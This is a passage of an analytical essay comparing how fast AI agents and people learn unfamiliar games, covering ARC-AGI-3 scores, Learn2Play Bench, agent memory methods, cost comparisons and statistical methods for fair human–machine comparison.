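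On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Anthropic's programming software and 99.2% with Schema. With Schema, it finished all 183 levels using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games with individual parts of Schema removed. Its score fell from 72.9% to 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of code, and to 52.4% when failed predictions no longer stopped a plan. In one game, its plan relied on reusing a refuelling station, and it continued for 42 actions after the first sign that this would not work.

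An elaborate harness isn't always necessary. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four designs that all let the model write and run code. With older models, switching to a better model or allowing more reasoning often affected results more than the choice of design did. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the baseline while keeping only a written description of each game. Zeng and colleagues ran the same model at the same effort in OpenAI's ordinary programming software, and it won only 15 of the 25 games. The two setups presumably differed mostly in their prompts and in how the software managed the session.

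Both studies used games that had been public for months, and Rodionov warns that his results show only that models have mastered the public set. It is unclear how difficult that set is compared with the hidden ones. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier, but its current policy says they are harder than the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better, but one model is weak evidence.

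The format of the games may be another handicap. People see a coloured picture, while models in the official test receive rows of numbers. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. With numbers alone, it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and when it also had a description of the layout and could run code, it finished in six. The human baseline is about ten. Banwait tried each form only once, so the exact numbers mean little. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score also shows that the strongest models no longer need the picture. Banwait's own agent, which runs an open model offline on a single graphics card, scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games, so learning these games efficiently is still much harder for a small offline system.

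### How much of the rise is faster learning?

Part of the rise came from a change of harness that removed a handicap. This change accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores, and the handicap probably made the models of early 2026 look worse at learning than they were. The change can't explain the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September, because both scores come from the standard harness. News reports often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but that gap reflects a different harness as well as a different model.

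Practice on similar games could explain part of the remaining rise. Since March, any developer has been able to train a model on imitations of the 25 public games, and the foundation suspects that developers did the same with its earlier puzzles. The hidden games have different rules but share the same grid, controls and sequence of levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible reasons for Opus 5's jump to 30%, which Anthropic had not explained. ARC Prize's results give this some indirect support. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score similarly on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles (83.9% and 81.7%), but they score 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If the scores depended only on general reasoning ability, the gap should be smaller, although the two models may also have used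 different harnesses.

If developers did train models this way, the results would still show learning, as the quick successes of Harlow's experienced monkeys did. A model with the same kind of experience would learn grid games quickly, but it might not learn other tasks quickly. That would require far transfer, which people rarely show in experiments.

Results on other benchmarks suggest that the ability is somewhat broader. DiG-bench is a set of text games where the player must discover hidden rules from short strings of letters and numbers. It came out in August 2026, only weeks before GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had little time to train on imitations of it. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness at maximum effort, and all 21 with Schema. On MazeBench, which takes tens of thousands of actions, Astra with Schema matched the median of the top 50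 human players. All of these tests are games, however, and two of the three results needed a special harness.

A lower action count also doesn't always mean faster learning. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 30 actions for someone who knows the rules. A person and an agent each spend 20 actions discovering the rules. The person then takes an imperfect route of 40 actions, while the agent thinks before it moves and finds the shortest one. The agent uses 50 actions and the person 60, although they learned equally fast. The human testers had little reason to plan so carefully, because the foundation paid them for finishing games, not for saving moves.

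Astra's result therefore shows that a model can discover the rules of a short, unfamiliar game and win it in fewer moves than a typical person who also wins. There is suggestive but much weaker evidence that this comes from a general ability to learn. The benchmark's makers have also been cautious. Before the high scores, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that mastering ARC-AGI-3 would not mean a system had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). After Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still missing.

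## Do machines improve with repeated practice as people do?

Psychologists usually plot how performance changes over repeated attempts, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only a player's first time through a game. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and college students play the same unfamiliar games repeatedly. Most of the agents improved faster than the average student, but the best student scores were higher than any agent's.

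### Twenty games with hidden rules

The benchmark consists of 20 text games whose rules are new or deliberately contrary to common sense. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. In another, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he rejects. The player reads a description, picks from a list of allowed actions and sees what happens. Each complete play, called an episode, ends with a score. Ten games repeat exactly from one episode to the next, while the other ten keep their rules but change details such as the menu or the guests.

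Players had ten episodes of each of the five hardest games and five of each of the others. Every agent made three trials of each game, with no memory of earlier trials. The models' weights stayed fixed, so an agent could carry knowledge from one episode to the next only in its context or in notes kept by its harness. Between 21 and 30 students played each game. They could not use code or AI tools, and the team paid bonuses for the highest scores.

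Li and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 100 is the best possible score, or an estimate of it. With $z_{r,t}$ for the score in episode t of trial r, $y_t$ for the average over the R trials, and T for the number of episodes, the four metrics for one game are

$$\text{Max} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\max_t z_{r,t}, \qquad \text{Mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t$$

$$\text{learning gain} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t-\sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t\right), \qquad \text{learning slope} = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

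Learning gain is the average score over the last k episodes minus the average score over the first k, where k is 2 in a five-episode game and 3 in a ten-episode game. Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode. In the overall averages, the five hardest games count three times as much as the others.

Here are two invented agents, each with one trial of a five-episode game:

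| Scores | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50, 60, 60 | 60 | 44 | 35 | 11 |
| 80, 85, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 87 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The second agent plays better in every episode but has much lower scores for learning, because it had little left to gain.

The real results include eleven models run in OpenCode, an open-source harness that gives a model access to files and a command line. Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

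| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Best three | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
| Best five | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
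| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

### The best of 25 students

The top row suggests that people still learn faster than machines, but Li and colleagues picked those students by their peak scores. A different student can hold the record in each game, so perhaps nobody could score 84.3 across all 20. The agents' peaks, by contrast, are averages over three trials.

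Picking the top scorer from a large group raises the figure even if everyone is equally good. Suppose 25 students have the same ability and their peak scores vary by chance around 50, with a standard deviation of 15. The best would score about 79 on average. Some of the real students were surely better than others, but nobody can tell from the top score how much of it was luck.

The human advantage disappears as more students are included. The slope for the best five students, 4.62, is lower than the slopes of five of the eleven models in OpenCode. The average student's slope is lower than those of nine models, and only GPT-5 Mini had a lower peak than the average student. Even the best student records have a lower mean score than Opus 5.5 or Astra, so these students had excellent episodes but were less consistent than those two models.

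The students' slopes are also less reliable than the agents' because some students' records are incomplete. The selection rule guarantees only two scored episodes for each game's human curve. If a student scores 20, then 60, and stops, the slope is 40 points per episode, which few players could sustain.

### A slope needs room to rise

Among models in OpenCode, Qwen 3.8 Max has the steepest slope but the fourth-highest peak. It probably started lower than Opus 5.5. Subtracting half the learning gain from the mean gives a rough starting level of 39 for Qwen and 50 for Opus 5.5. By this estimate, Qwen closed about 41% of the gap between its starting level and 100, while Opus 5.5 closed about 46%, so Opus 5.5 improved more relative to the room it had to improve.

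The slope can also miss fast learning in people. In PrimordialSoup, a game about chemical recipes, the best student scored 100 in the first episode and averaged 100 over all recorded episodes, so a line through those scores is flat. GPT-6 Astra took an average of three episodes to reach 100 and had a slope of 10.36. Most people would say the student learned faster, since the student must have found good recipes during the first episode, but the slope measures only improvement between episodes.

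The slope also varied by chance from one trial to another, with a standard deviation of 1.18 for Qwen and 1.13 for Astra. The difference between their slopes is only 0.42, so it is almost no evidence of which model learns faster.

### Repetition and recovery

To find out how people and agents used their experience, Li and colleagues compared the top three student records with six methods that all ran Claude Opus 5. They measured how much of one episode's sequence of actions reappeared in the next:

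$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}$$

M is the number of actions in matching stretches, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two sequences. Two ten-action episodes with six matching actions have a similarity of 0.6. In the games that repeated exactly, the average similarity was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents.

The students also recovered better from setbacks. After a drop in score, students beat all of their earlier scores in the next episode a third of the time, compared with 22% for agents. This is weak evidence, since it rests on only 39 drops by students, and choosing people by their highest scores favours those who set new records. One of the agent methods also kept no memory between episodes, so it couldn't have learned from a setback. The bonuses for top scores may also have encouraged students to take risks on new strategies.

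Results from individual games suggest that the difference is real, at least in some cases. In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make more valuable gems. After several failed attempts, an agent running Opus 5 concluded that some combinations were impossible and kept repeating the recipes it knew. The best student outscored Opus 5.5 in this game. Agents did better when success required long calculations. In Model Auditor, players send test inputs to a machine and predict its outputs. Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the hidden rule and scored 100, while the two best students had almost stopped testing by the fourth episode. The students were not allowed to write programs, so the comparison also reflects a difference in tools.

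*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares groups of people with groups of models in a game where each player submits a number without seeing the others', and the numbers have to add up to a secret target. When groups learned only whether their total was too high or too low, people needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each successive game. Groups of models showed no clear improvement, although every earlier result stayed in their context.

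In this game, the models changed their answers too often. In large groups that were told the exact size of the error, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, which made it easier for the others to adjust, but no model did this. These were older models, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones might do better. People's advantage in this game came from knowing when to keep their number, so a high rate of exploration is not a reliable sign of good learning in general.

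### What an agent carries into the next episode

Li and colleagues tested the six methods with three models. The table shows how much each method helped.

| What the agent keeps | Average Max | Slope, Kimi K3 | Slope, Opus 5 | Slope, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3 | 0.42 | −1.08 | 0.36 |
| Complete records of earlier episodes | 57.6 | 4.69 | 2.87 | 1.56 |
| Short reflections on each episode (Reflexion) | 60.0 | 3.35 | 2.93 | 0.97 |
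| General lessons from each episode (ReasoningBank) | 57.3 | 2.59 | 2.85 | 0.00 |
| A prompt revised after each episode (EvoTest) | 58.7 | 1.01 | 2.52 | 1.61 |
| Procedures from successful episodes (Agent Workflow Memory) | 51.3 | 0.62 | 0.43 | −0.98 |

Agents without memory hardly improved, as one would expect with fixed weights. They still reached an average peak of 52.3, above the average student's 43.6, so a high peak after several attempts isn't evidence of learning between attempts. *CogEvolution* (2026) also found a flat curve over 100 practice opportunities when a standard language model simulated a student.

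Complete records gave the best results with Kimi K3, beating every method that condensed the experience. One reason is that a summary can turn a single failure into a rule. In GemForge, an agent using EvoTest fused jade with opal once and got slag. Its prompt later included a rule against any fusion of that kind or the next, which ruled out combinations it had never tested, and its score then stayed at 83. An agent with the full record could have seen that the rule was based on one attempt. With Opus 5, however, complete records did not lead on any of the four metrics.

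The harness mattered at least as much. Moving Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code raised its peak from 74.5 to 81.8, and moving GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI's Codex raised its slope from 3.71 to 5.66. With Kimi K3 and Opus 5, OpenCode produced higher peaks than all six methods, but with GPT-5 Mini it did worse than all of them, including the one with no memory. This is perhaps because OpenCode lets the model choose what to reread, and a weak model chooses poorly.

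A rising score can also come from memorizing actions that happened to work. GPT-5 Mini served the king the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its episodes, even though he sometimes rejected it. To test for this, Li and colleagues compared games that changed between episodes with versions that stayed the same. Changing the details reduced Claude Sonnet 5's slope from 4.90 to 2.23 but Opus 5's only from 4.10 to 3.51. In the office game, Opus 5 learned which objects on a boss's desk went with which preferences and got the highest possible score with bosses it had never met. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and got about half that score.

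### Twenty Questions in 2025

An earlier comparison found a clearer human lead. For *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited eight students to play 20 rounds of Twenty Questions. The player had to identify one of 157 known words, such as "trombone" or "spinach", by asking yes-or-no questions. A player who halves the list with each question needs at most eight questions, since seven answers can distinguish only 128 words. Players could improve by learning to split the list more evenly.

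Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 played 50 rounds each and kept updating a written strategy. Claude gained most of its advantage over a copy of itself without memory in the first five rounds. GPT-4o gained little, and DeepSeek got worse after about five rounds. The eight students often improved after a single game, and after 20 rounds all of them had a higher average score than Claude.

Because that average covered every round so far, it mixed initial skill with later improvement. If a player scores 0.2 in each of the first ten rounds and 0.4 in each of the next ten, the average rises only from 0.2 to 0.3, half of the actual improvement. Eight students are also a small sample. The study is mainly useful as a record of how weakly models learned from their own experience in early 2025. By late 2026, the average student no longer had such a lead in Li and colleagues' games.

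### Longer practice with fixed weights

According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most deployed agents still have fixed weights because repeated retraining is expensive and complicated. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that saves a short account of each task and retrieves the accounts that proved useful. They ran it repeatedly through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, its success rate rose from 63.0% to 82.6% over 15 passes, and more than 70% of the gain came by the fifth pass.

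The curve looks like a human practice curve, but the agent attempted the same 500 problems each time. An agent that only saved the solutions it happened to find would improve in much the same way. Nie and colleagues also gave a fresh agent stored experience from earlier runs of another benchmark, and its average score on that benchmark rose from 20.6 to 48.4. This doesn't show how well the knowledge would carry over to different work, because the experience came from the same benchmark.

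Long practice can also make an agent worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents manage their own notes over 400 steps of grid puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

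Part of each fall is probably due to chance, because the best point is the highest of several measurements. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended clearly worse than they had been without notes, and only Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain.

In a more controlled test, GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory. After ten rounds of revising its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions, it solved only 10 of the 19. It still solved all 19 when it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, so the decline came from the repeated rewriting, which had merged different kinds of puzzle and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Agents that could choose what to keep mostly saved the original puzzles and solutions, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize everything.

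*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) likewise found that agents usually benefited from long sequences of tasks, and that simply retaining context worked about as well on average as using written skills. Weaker models rarely reused the skills they had written.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) simulates something closer to weeks of office work, with 120 jobs of five assignments each. In one job, an engineer maintains an old processor design and has to reuse findings from the first assignment in the later ones. An agent works through all the jobs in order, keeps its memory throughout and can start an assignment only after passing the one before. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments when allowed a second attempt after feedback, in about 59 hours of running time.

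The benchmark's low completion rates are weak evidence of whether agents learn. The median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of jobs but completed all five in only 8.3%. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would complete all five in 9.5% of jobs. The later assignments are also harder. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring the value of memory between jobs would require comparing the agents with ones whose memory is reset before each job.

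### Training new skills into the weights

Developers can avoid an ever-growing pile of notes by training the experience into the model. *Cortex* (2026) measures how much of the benefit survives when the notes are gone. If a is the model's original score, b its score with the relevant text in its context, and c the retrained model's score without that text, then

$$\text{consolidation rate} = \frac{c-a}{b-a}$$

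If the text raises a model's score from 40% to 80% and the retrained model scores 70% without the text, the consolidation rate is 75%. A separate retention rate measures how much of its other abilities the retrained model has kept.

Machines have more trouble retaining skills than learning them. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), three training methods brought a model to between 77% and 84% on one group of tool-using skills, but its performance on them collapsed as training moved on to other groups. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, reports that training a robot's model on one task after another can help it learn new tasks better than using methods designed to prevent forgetting, though it retains less of the old tasks.

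Stored text doesn't fade in this way, so the main danger for an agent with fixed weights is that it rewrites its notes badly or that they go out of date. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts a higher score on the next attempt as lasting learning only if the gain also survives delay and interference from other work, remains open to revision and carries over to new cases. None of these experiments brought people and agents back to the same task after weeks of other work, so it is still unknown which would have kept more of what they learned.

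## What would a fair comparison require?

Before anyone plays a game, researchers comparing people and machines choose what to count, whom to test and how to treat players who give up. Any of these choices can change whether people or machines come out ahead, so a fair comparison needs a reason for each.

### Actions, hours or dollars

The ARC Prize Foundation counts actions because both people and programs take them, and because a learner that tries things at random takes many. It uses this count as a single proxy for time, data, computation and risk.

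Comparing costs instead can reverse the ranking. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or $342 per game. People received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 per win. The table assumes they finish 42% of their games, as they did on the public set.

| What the price covers | Person | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's price relative to a person's |
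|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $15 to $18 | $342 | About 20 times |
| One finished game | $35 to $42 | $342 | 8 to 10 times |
| One attempt, counting only the energy a brain uses | $0.0007 | $342 | About 500,000 times |

Astra used about half as many actions as the median person but cost more. The last row uses ARC Prize's estimate of what a brain's energy would cost as electricity. It is the least fair of the three comparisons, because Astra's price also covers chips, staff and any profit OpenAI makes. The human figures are rough too. The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people, or about six each rather than nine, and at six games per session each attempt would cost nearly 50% more.

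Money is also a poor main unit because a price cut would make the same model look like a better learner. But cost does include thinking between moves, which a count of actions leaves out.

Measuring learning in hours favours whichever learner runs on faster hardware. Counting episodes favours a cautious player, who may learn in one long game what a reckless player learns in twenty short ones. Tokens have no agreed human equivalent. Actions are probably the best main unit for unfamiliar games, since each one is a chance to get information from the game. A researcher should still record time, cost and any replaying of old experience, and if the rankings differ, report that rather than average the units into one score, which would hide the difference.

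### Who plays, and what they are paid for

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend giving people and algorithms the same trials, allowing for differences in their abilities, and following the ordinary rules of psychology experiments. Those rules include running a pilot study, randomizing the order of trials, checking that participants are paying attention, and paying them a fair wage. Nobody on the research team should be a participant.

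Few benchmark reports include enough detail for a reader to check any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, reports should give the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Reports should also explain the choice of any human result that is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's. ARC-AGI-3's baseline, the median of those who finished, would need such an explanation.

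The people tested have to suit the question, such as members of the public for a claim about ordinary human learning, or trained programmers for a decision about replacing programmers. The sample also has to be large enough. If 6 out of 10 people finish a game, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If 30 out of 50 finish, the range narrows to 45–74%.

Pay affects how long people persist. The foundation found that a few participants rushed through the games and often dropped hard ones to try more of the easy ones. It attributed this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and excluded their sessions. But these participants may have understood the $5 bonus correctly. Excluding them probably makes people look more persistent than they are, while models' careless runs still count.

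A better scheme would assign each person a fixed set of games and a fixed period for each, so that people gain nothing by leaving a game early. It would pay them for each level they finish, with a small bonus for using few actions. Testers would then need to tell the models that actions count too. OpenAI notes that models in the ARC-AGI-3 tests are not told how they will be scored.

### Counting the people who give up

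Suppose eight people play a game with a limit of 300 actions. Five finish it, after 40, 80, 100, 200 and 240 actions. Two give up after 120, and one is still playing at the limit. A researcher who drops the three non-finishers will report a median of 100 actions.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, keeps all eight. Statisticians call the two people who gave up censored: nobody knows how many actions they would have needed, but it was more than 120. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) gives as

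$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{u_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

S(t) is the share of people who have not finished after t actions. The product runs over every point u at which somebody finishes, d is the number who finish at u, and n is the number still playing just before u.

| Actions | What happens | Still playing just before | Estimated share not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | One finishes | 8 | 88% |
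| 80 | One finishes | 7 | 75% |
| 100 | One finishes | 6 | 63% |
| 120 | Two give up | 5 | 63% |
| 200 | One finishes | 3 | 42% |
| 240 | One finishes | 2 | 21% |
| 300 | One reaches the limit | 1 | 21% |

The share first falls below half at 200 actions, so the estimated median is 200. Dropping the non-finishers halved the apparent learning time.

The method assumes that people who gave up had the same prospects as those who played on, which is doubtful because people tend to quit when they are doing badly. A researcher can check how much this matters by calculating the two extreme cases. If neither of the two who quit would ever have finished, the median is still 200, but the share of people who have not finished by the limit rises from 21% to 38%. If both would have won on their next action, which is the most generous assumption, the median is 121, still higher than 100.

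Researchers who study animals and robots already include failures in their analyses. *Behavioural type drives discovery and exploitation of a novel foraging task* includes wild squirrels that never solved the puzzle. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, keeps every run without a success and treats the success time of an outright failure as infinite.

Studies of unfamiliar games can leave out non-finishers in less obvious ways. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to complete three ARC-AGI-3 games while thinking aloud. Their data cover 64 people but include only the 144 games those people won, so up to 48 games are missing. The definition of an attempt also affects who is counted. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) counted any puzzle that someone looked at for more than five seconds, while ARC-AGI-3 required more than 30 actions. Someone who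 quit after 20 moves would count as a failure under a rule like the first but would be left out under the second.

Analysing each level separately preserves more information than analysing whole games. Only two of the 14 people who tried the public game bp35 finished it, so it has no median completion time. But at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels, according to ARC Prize's records, so there is plenty of data on how people learned the early rules.

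### What a learner knows and what it can show

A learner can fail because it lacks an ability or because something stops it from using one. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they know about gravity and just have poor control of their hands.

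Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the shape of his throat didn't explain the failure.

Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, machine limits on people, and adapting the task to each. For grid games, an experimenter could restrict a model's record of play to roughly what a person remembers, show people rows of digits instead of a picture, or give each learner the format that suits it best. If reading digits made people as slow as models, the format would explain much of the gap. OpenAI adapted the task to the machine when it let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves.

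An experiment by Cowley and colleagues shows how hard it is to remove every obstacle to a fair comparison. In it, 134 people and a neural network learned to sort computer-generated objects into classes, with five examples of each old class and one example of a new class. The objects were meaningless and had letters for names, so that people could not use what they already knew. People also saw blurred reminders of the examples, so that the test would not measure their memory.

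| Accuracy | People, easy | Network, easy | People, hard | Network, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with five examples | 95% | 93% | 72% | 80% |
| Class with one example | 96% | 54% | 70% | 37% |

Cowley and colleagues attribute the network's apparent inability to learn from one example to its poor handling of unequal numbers of examples. It classified each object by finding the most similar stored examples, and each old class had five that could match while the new class had one. Testing the network with one example of every class would show how much of the gap comes from this imbalance.

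Researchers can also try to measure understanding directly. Liu and colleagues marked when each player first described a rule correctly, which separates the time spent discovering a rule from the time spent learning to win with it. People recognized 4% of the rules before seeing them operate, and the language-model agents recognized 7% to 11%. The agents' written records may be more complete than what people say aloud, so the difference is weak evidence that agents anticipate more. Thinking aloud can also change how people play. The instructions prioritized detailed talk over speed, so their action counts would make a poor baseline.

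### Keeping the games new

A game stops being novel once developers can train on it or on close imitations. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark that keeps producing new games instead of relying on a fixed list. Designers or language models would change the rules, goals or number of players in existing games, or combine two games. Human players would then check that the new games are intuitive and learnable. Changing only the colours or starting positions would not be enough, because the player could reuse what it already knew. *AI GameStore* (2026) also proposes open-ended testing with human games.

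The designers have to decide how different a new game must be. Under the foundation's rule of thumb, two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. For example, if the separate solutions are 1,000 lines each and a joint solution takes only 900, the designers should change one of the games.

Even games that pass such a test can remind players of something they already know. In Liu and colleagues' data, humans drew on an analogy from outside the game in 26% of their wins, and agents did so in 22% of theirs. One agent compared a game to peg solitaire, and another recognized Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to ask players afterwards what a game reminded them of.

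A generator has to stay private and change over time to keep its games novel. A developer who obtained it could train a model on a million of its games, and the next game would then be new only in its details. A researcher can also measure how much novelty the old games have lost by testing a model on old and new games that people find equally hard. A model that does much better on the old ones has probably benefited from exposure to them or to something similar.

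Every new game needs new human results, but these are relatively cheap to collect. The foundation tested 414 candidate games to get its final 135. If each of the 486 participants attended once, their basic fees totaled $56,000 to $68,000, or about $410 to $500 for each game in the final set. Running Astra once on one game cost $342. The main expense is probably the designers' time.

### Fitting the curves

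With individual records of repeated play, a researcher can fit a curve to each learner. If y is the score of learner i on game j in round n, a simple version is

$$y_{ijn} = A_{ij} - (A_{ij}-S_{ij})\,e^{-r_{ij}(n-1)} + \text{noise}$$

where S is the starting level, A the asymptote and r the learning rate. A learner with S = 20, A = 80 and r = 0.3 scores 20 in the first round and about 62 in the fifth. A hierarchical model estimates all the individual curves together with the spread between them. It can divide the logarithm of the learning rate into parts:

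$$\log r_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, a is how quickly the learner learns in general, b is how easy the game is to learn, and c is how well this learner suits this game. If a varies a lot between people and c varies little, it makes sense to talk about a person's general learning speed. If c varies much more than a, a quick learner in one game may be slow in the next, and there is no general human rate to compare a machine with. The same breakdown works for the starting level and asymptote.

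Such models can understate differences between people, so the researcher should first simulate learners with known differences and check that the analysis finds them. The researcher should also inspect the individual records, because this formula would smooth out the jump in performance from a sudden insight.

Ten runs of one model show how much chance affects a single learner, while results from ten people also reflect differences between those people. So the useful result is the model's rank among the individual people, for example that it learns faster than 70% of them.

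Whether a person or an agent learned more can depend on the scale used to measure improvement. Suppose that practice raises a person's accuracy from 50% to 70% and an agent's from 90% to 98%. The person gained more in percentage points (20 versus 8), but the agent cut its error rate by a larger proportion (80% versus 40%).

| Measure of improvement | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 20 | 8 |
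| Log odds gained | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Share of errors removed | 40% | 80% |

Which learner appears to improve faster can depend on the scale used, and no scale is the correct one. This problem disappears if both learners start at the same score, because whichever is ahead after ten rounds will then be ahead on every scale that keeps scores in order. Designers should therefore prefer games in which both start near zero. Where that is impossible, they should report the starting level, rate and asymptote separately, and claim that one learner is faster only if the result holds on several scales.

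### A study that someone could run

A study of this kind is within reach of a well-funded laboratory:

1. The team writes down the decision that the result should inform, publishes its analysis plan, and tries everything out on a small pilot group.
2. Designers make 20 new games. Each keeps the same rules through ten rounds but changes the layout, so that repeating an old route doesn't work.
3. About 330 people play three games each in a 90-minute session, in random order, which gives 50 players per game. Thirty of them come back for six more sessions and play all the remaining games, to show whether the same people learn quickly throughout.
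4. Each model plays every game five times in a plain harness and five times in the best general-purpose one. It keeps its memory between rounds but starts every run afresh.
5. People and models have the same limit on actions. The team records why each attempt ended and keeps every attempt in the analysis.
6. Six months later, the team tests the newest models on ten of the old games and ten new ones, with new people for the new games.

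At ARC-AGI-3 prices, the first round of testing would cost about $67,000 for the people and $68,000 for one model as expensive as Astra. Thirty people would give only a rough estimate of how much learning speed varies.

### Can unlike learners be compared at all?

A sceptic could still object that matching conditions cannot make such different learners comparable. Making conditions equal in one respect often makes them unequal in another. If people receive digits because the model does, they have to read in a way that no one normally would. If the model loses its knowledge of games because a beginner has none, it is no longer the same model. A person given a perfect record of past moves also has to search it. Cowley and colleagues concede that their precautions did not make people and algorithms perfectly equivalent. On the sceptic's view, no learner has a learning speed independent of the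 test conditions, so even a very careful experiment could not measure one.

The objection is right about learning speed in the abstract, but a comparison tied to a stated decision needs far fewer controls. Suppose a company has to choose between an agent and a new employee for work with unfamiliar software. The employee can have the manual and a colleague to ask, and the agent can have its usual harness. The company then measures how long each takes to reach an acceptable error rate, and what that costs. It has no reason to take the manual away or correct for the agent's training, because those differences are part of what it is choosing between.

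This reply works only for the stated decision. The company's result might not hold for different software, and it would be little evidence of which learner is more general. The objection still mostly applies to claims about generality, because they cover tasks nobody has listed yet, under conditions nobody has fixed.

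## Does dangerous autonomy depend on learning quickly?

Companies that build frontier AI models have to decide whether each model is safe to release, and whether it is safe to use internally. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. A system could cross some of these thresholds with skills from its training alone, but crossing others probably requires learning things during a project that nobody could have taught it in advance.

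### What the thresholds require

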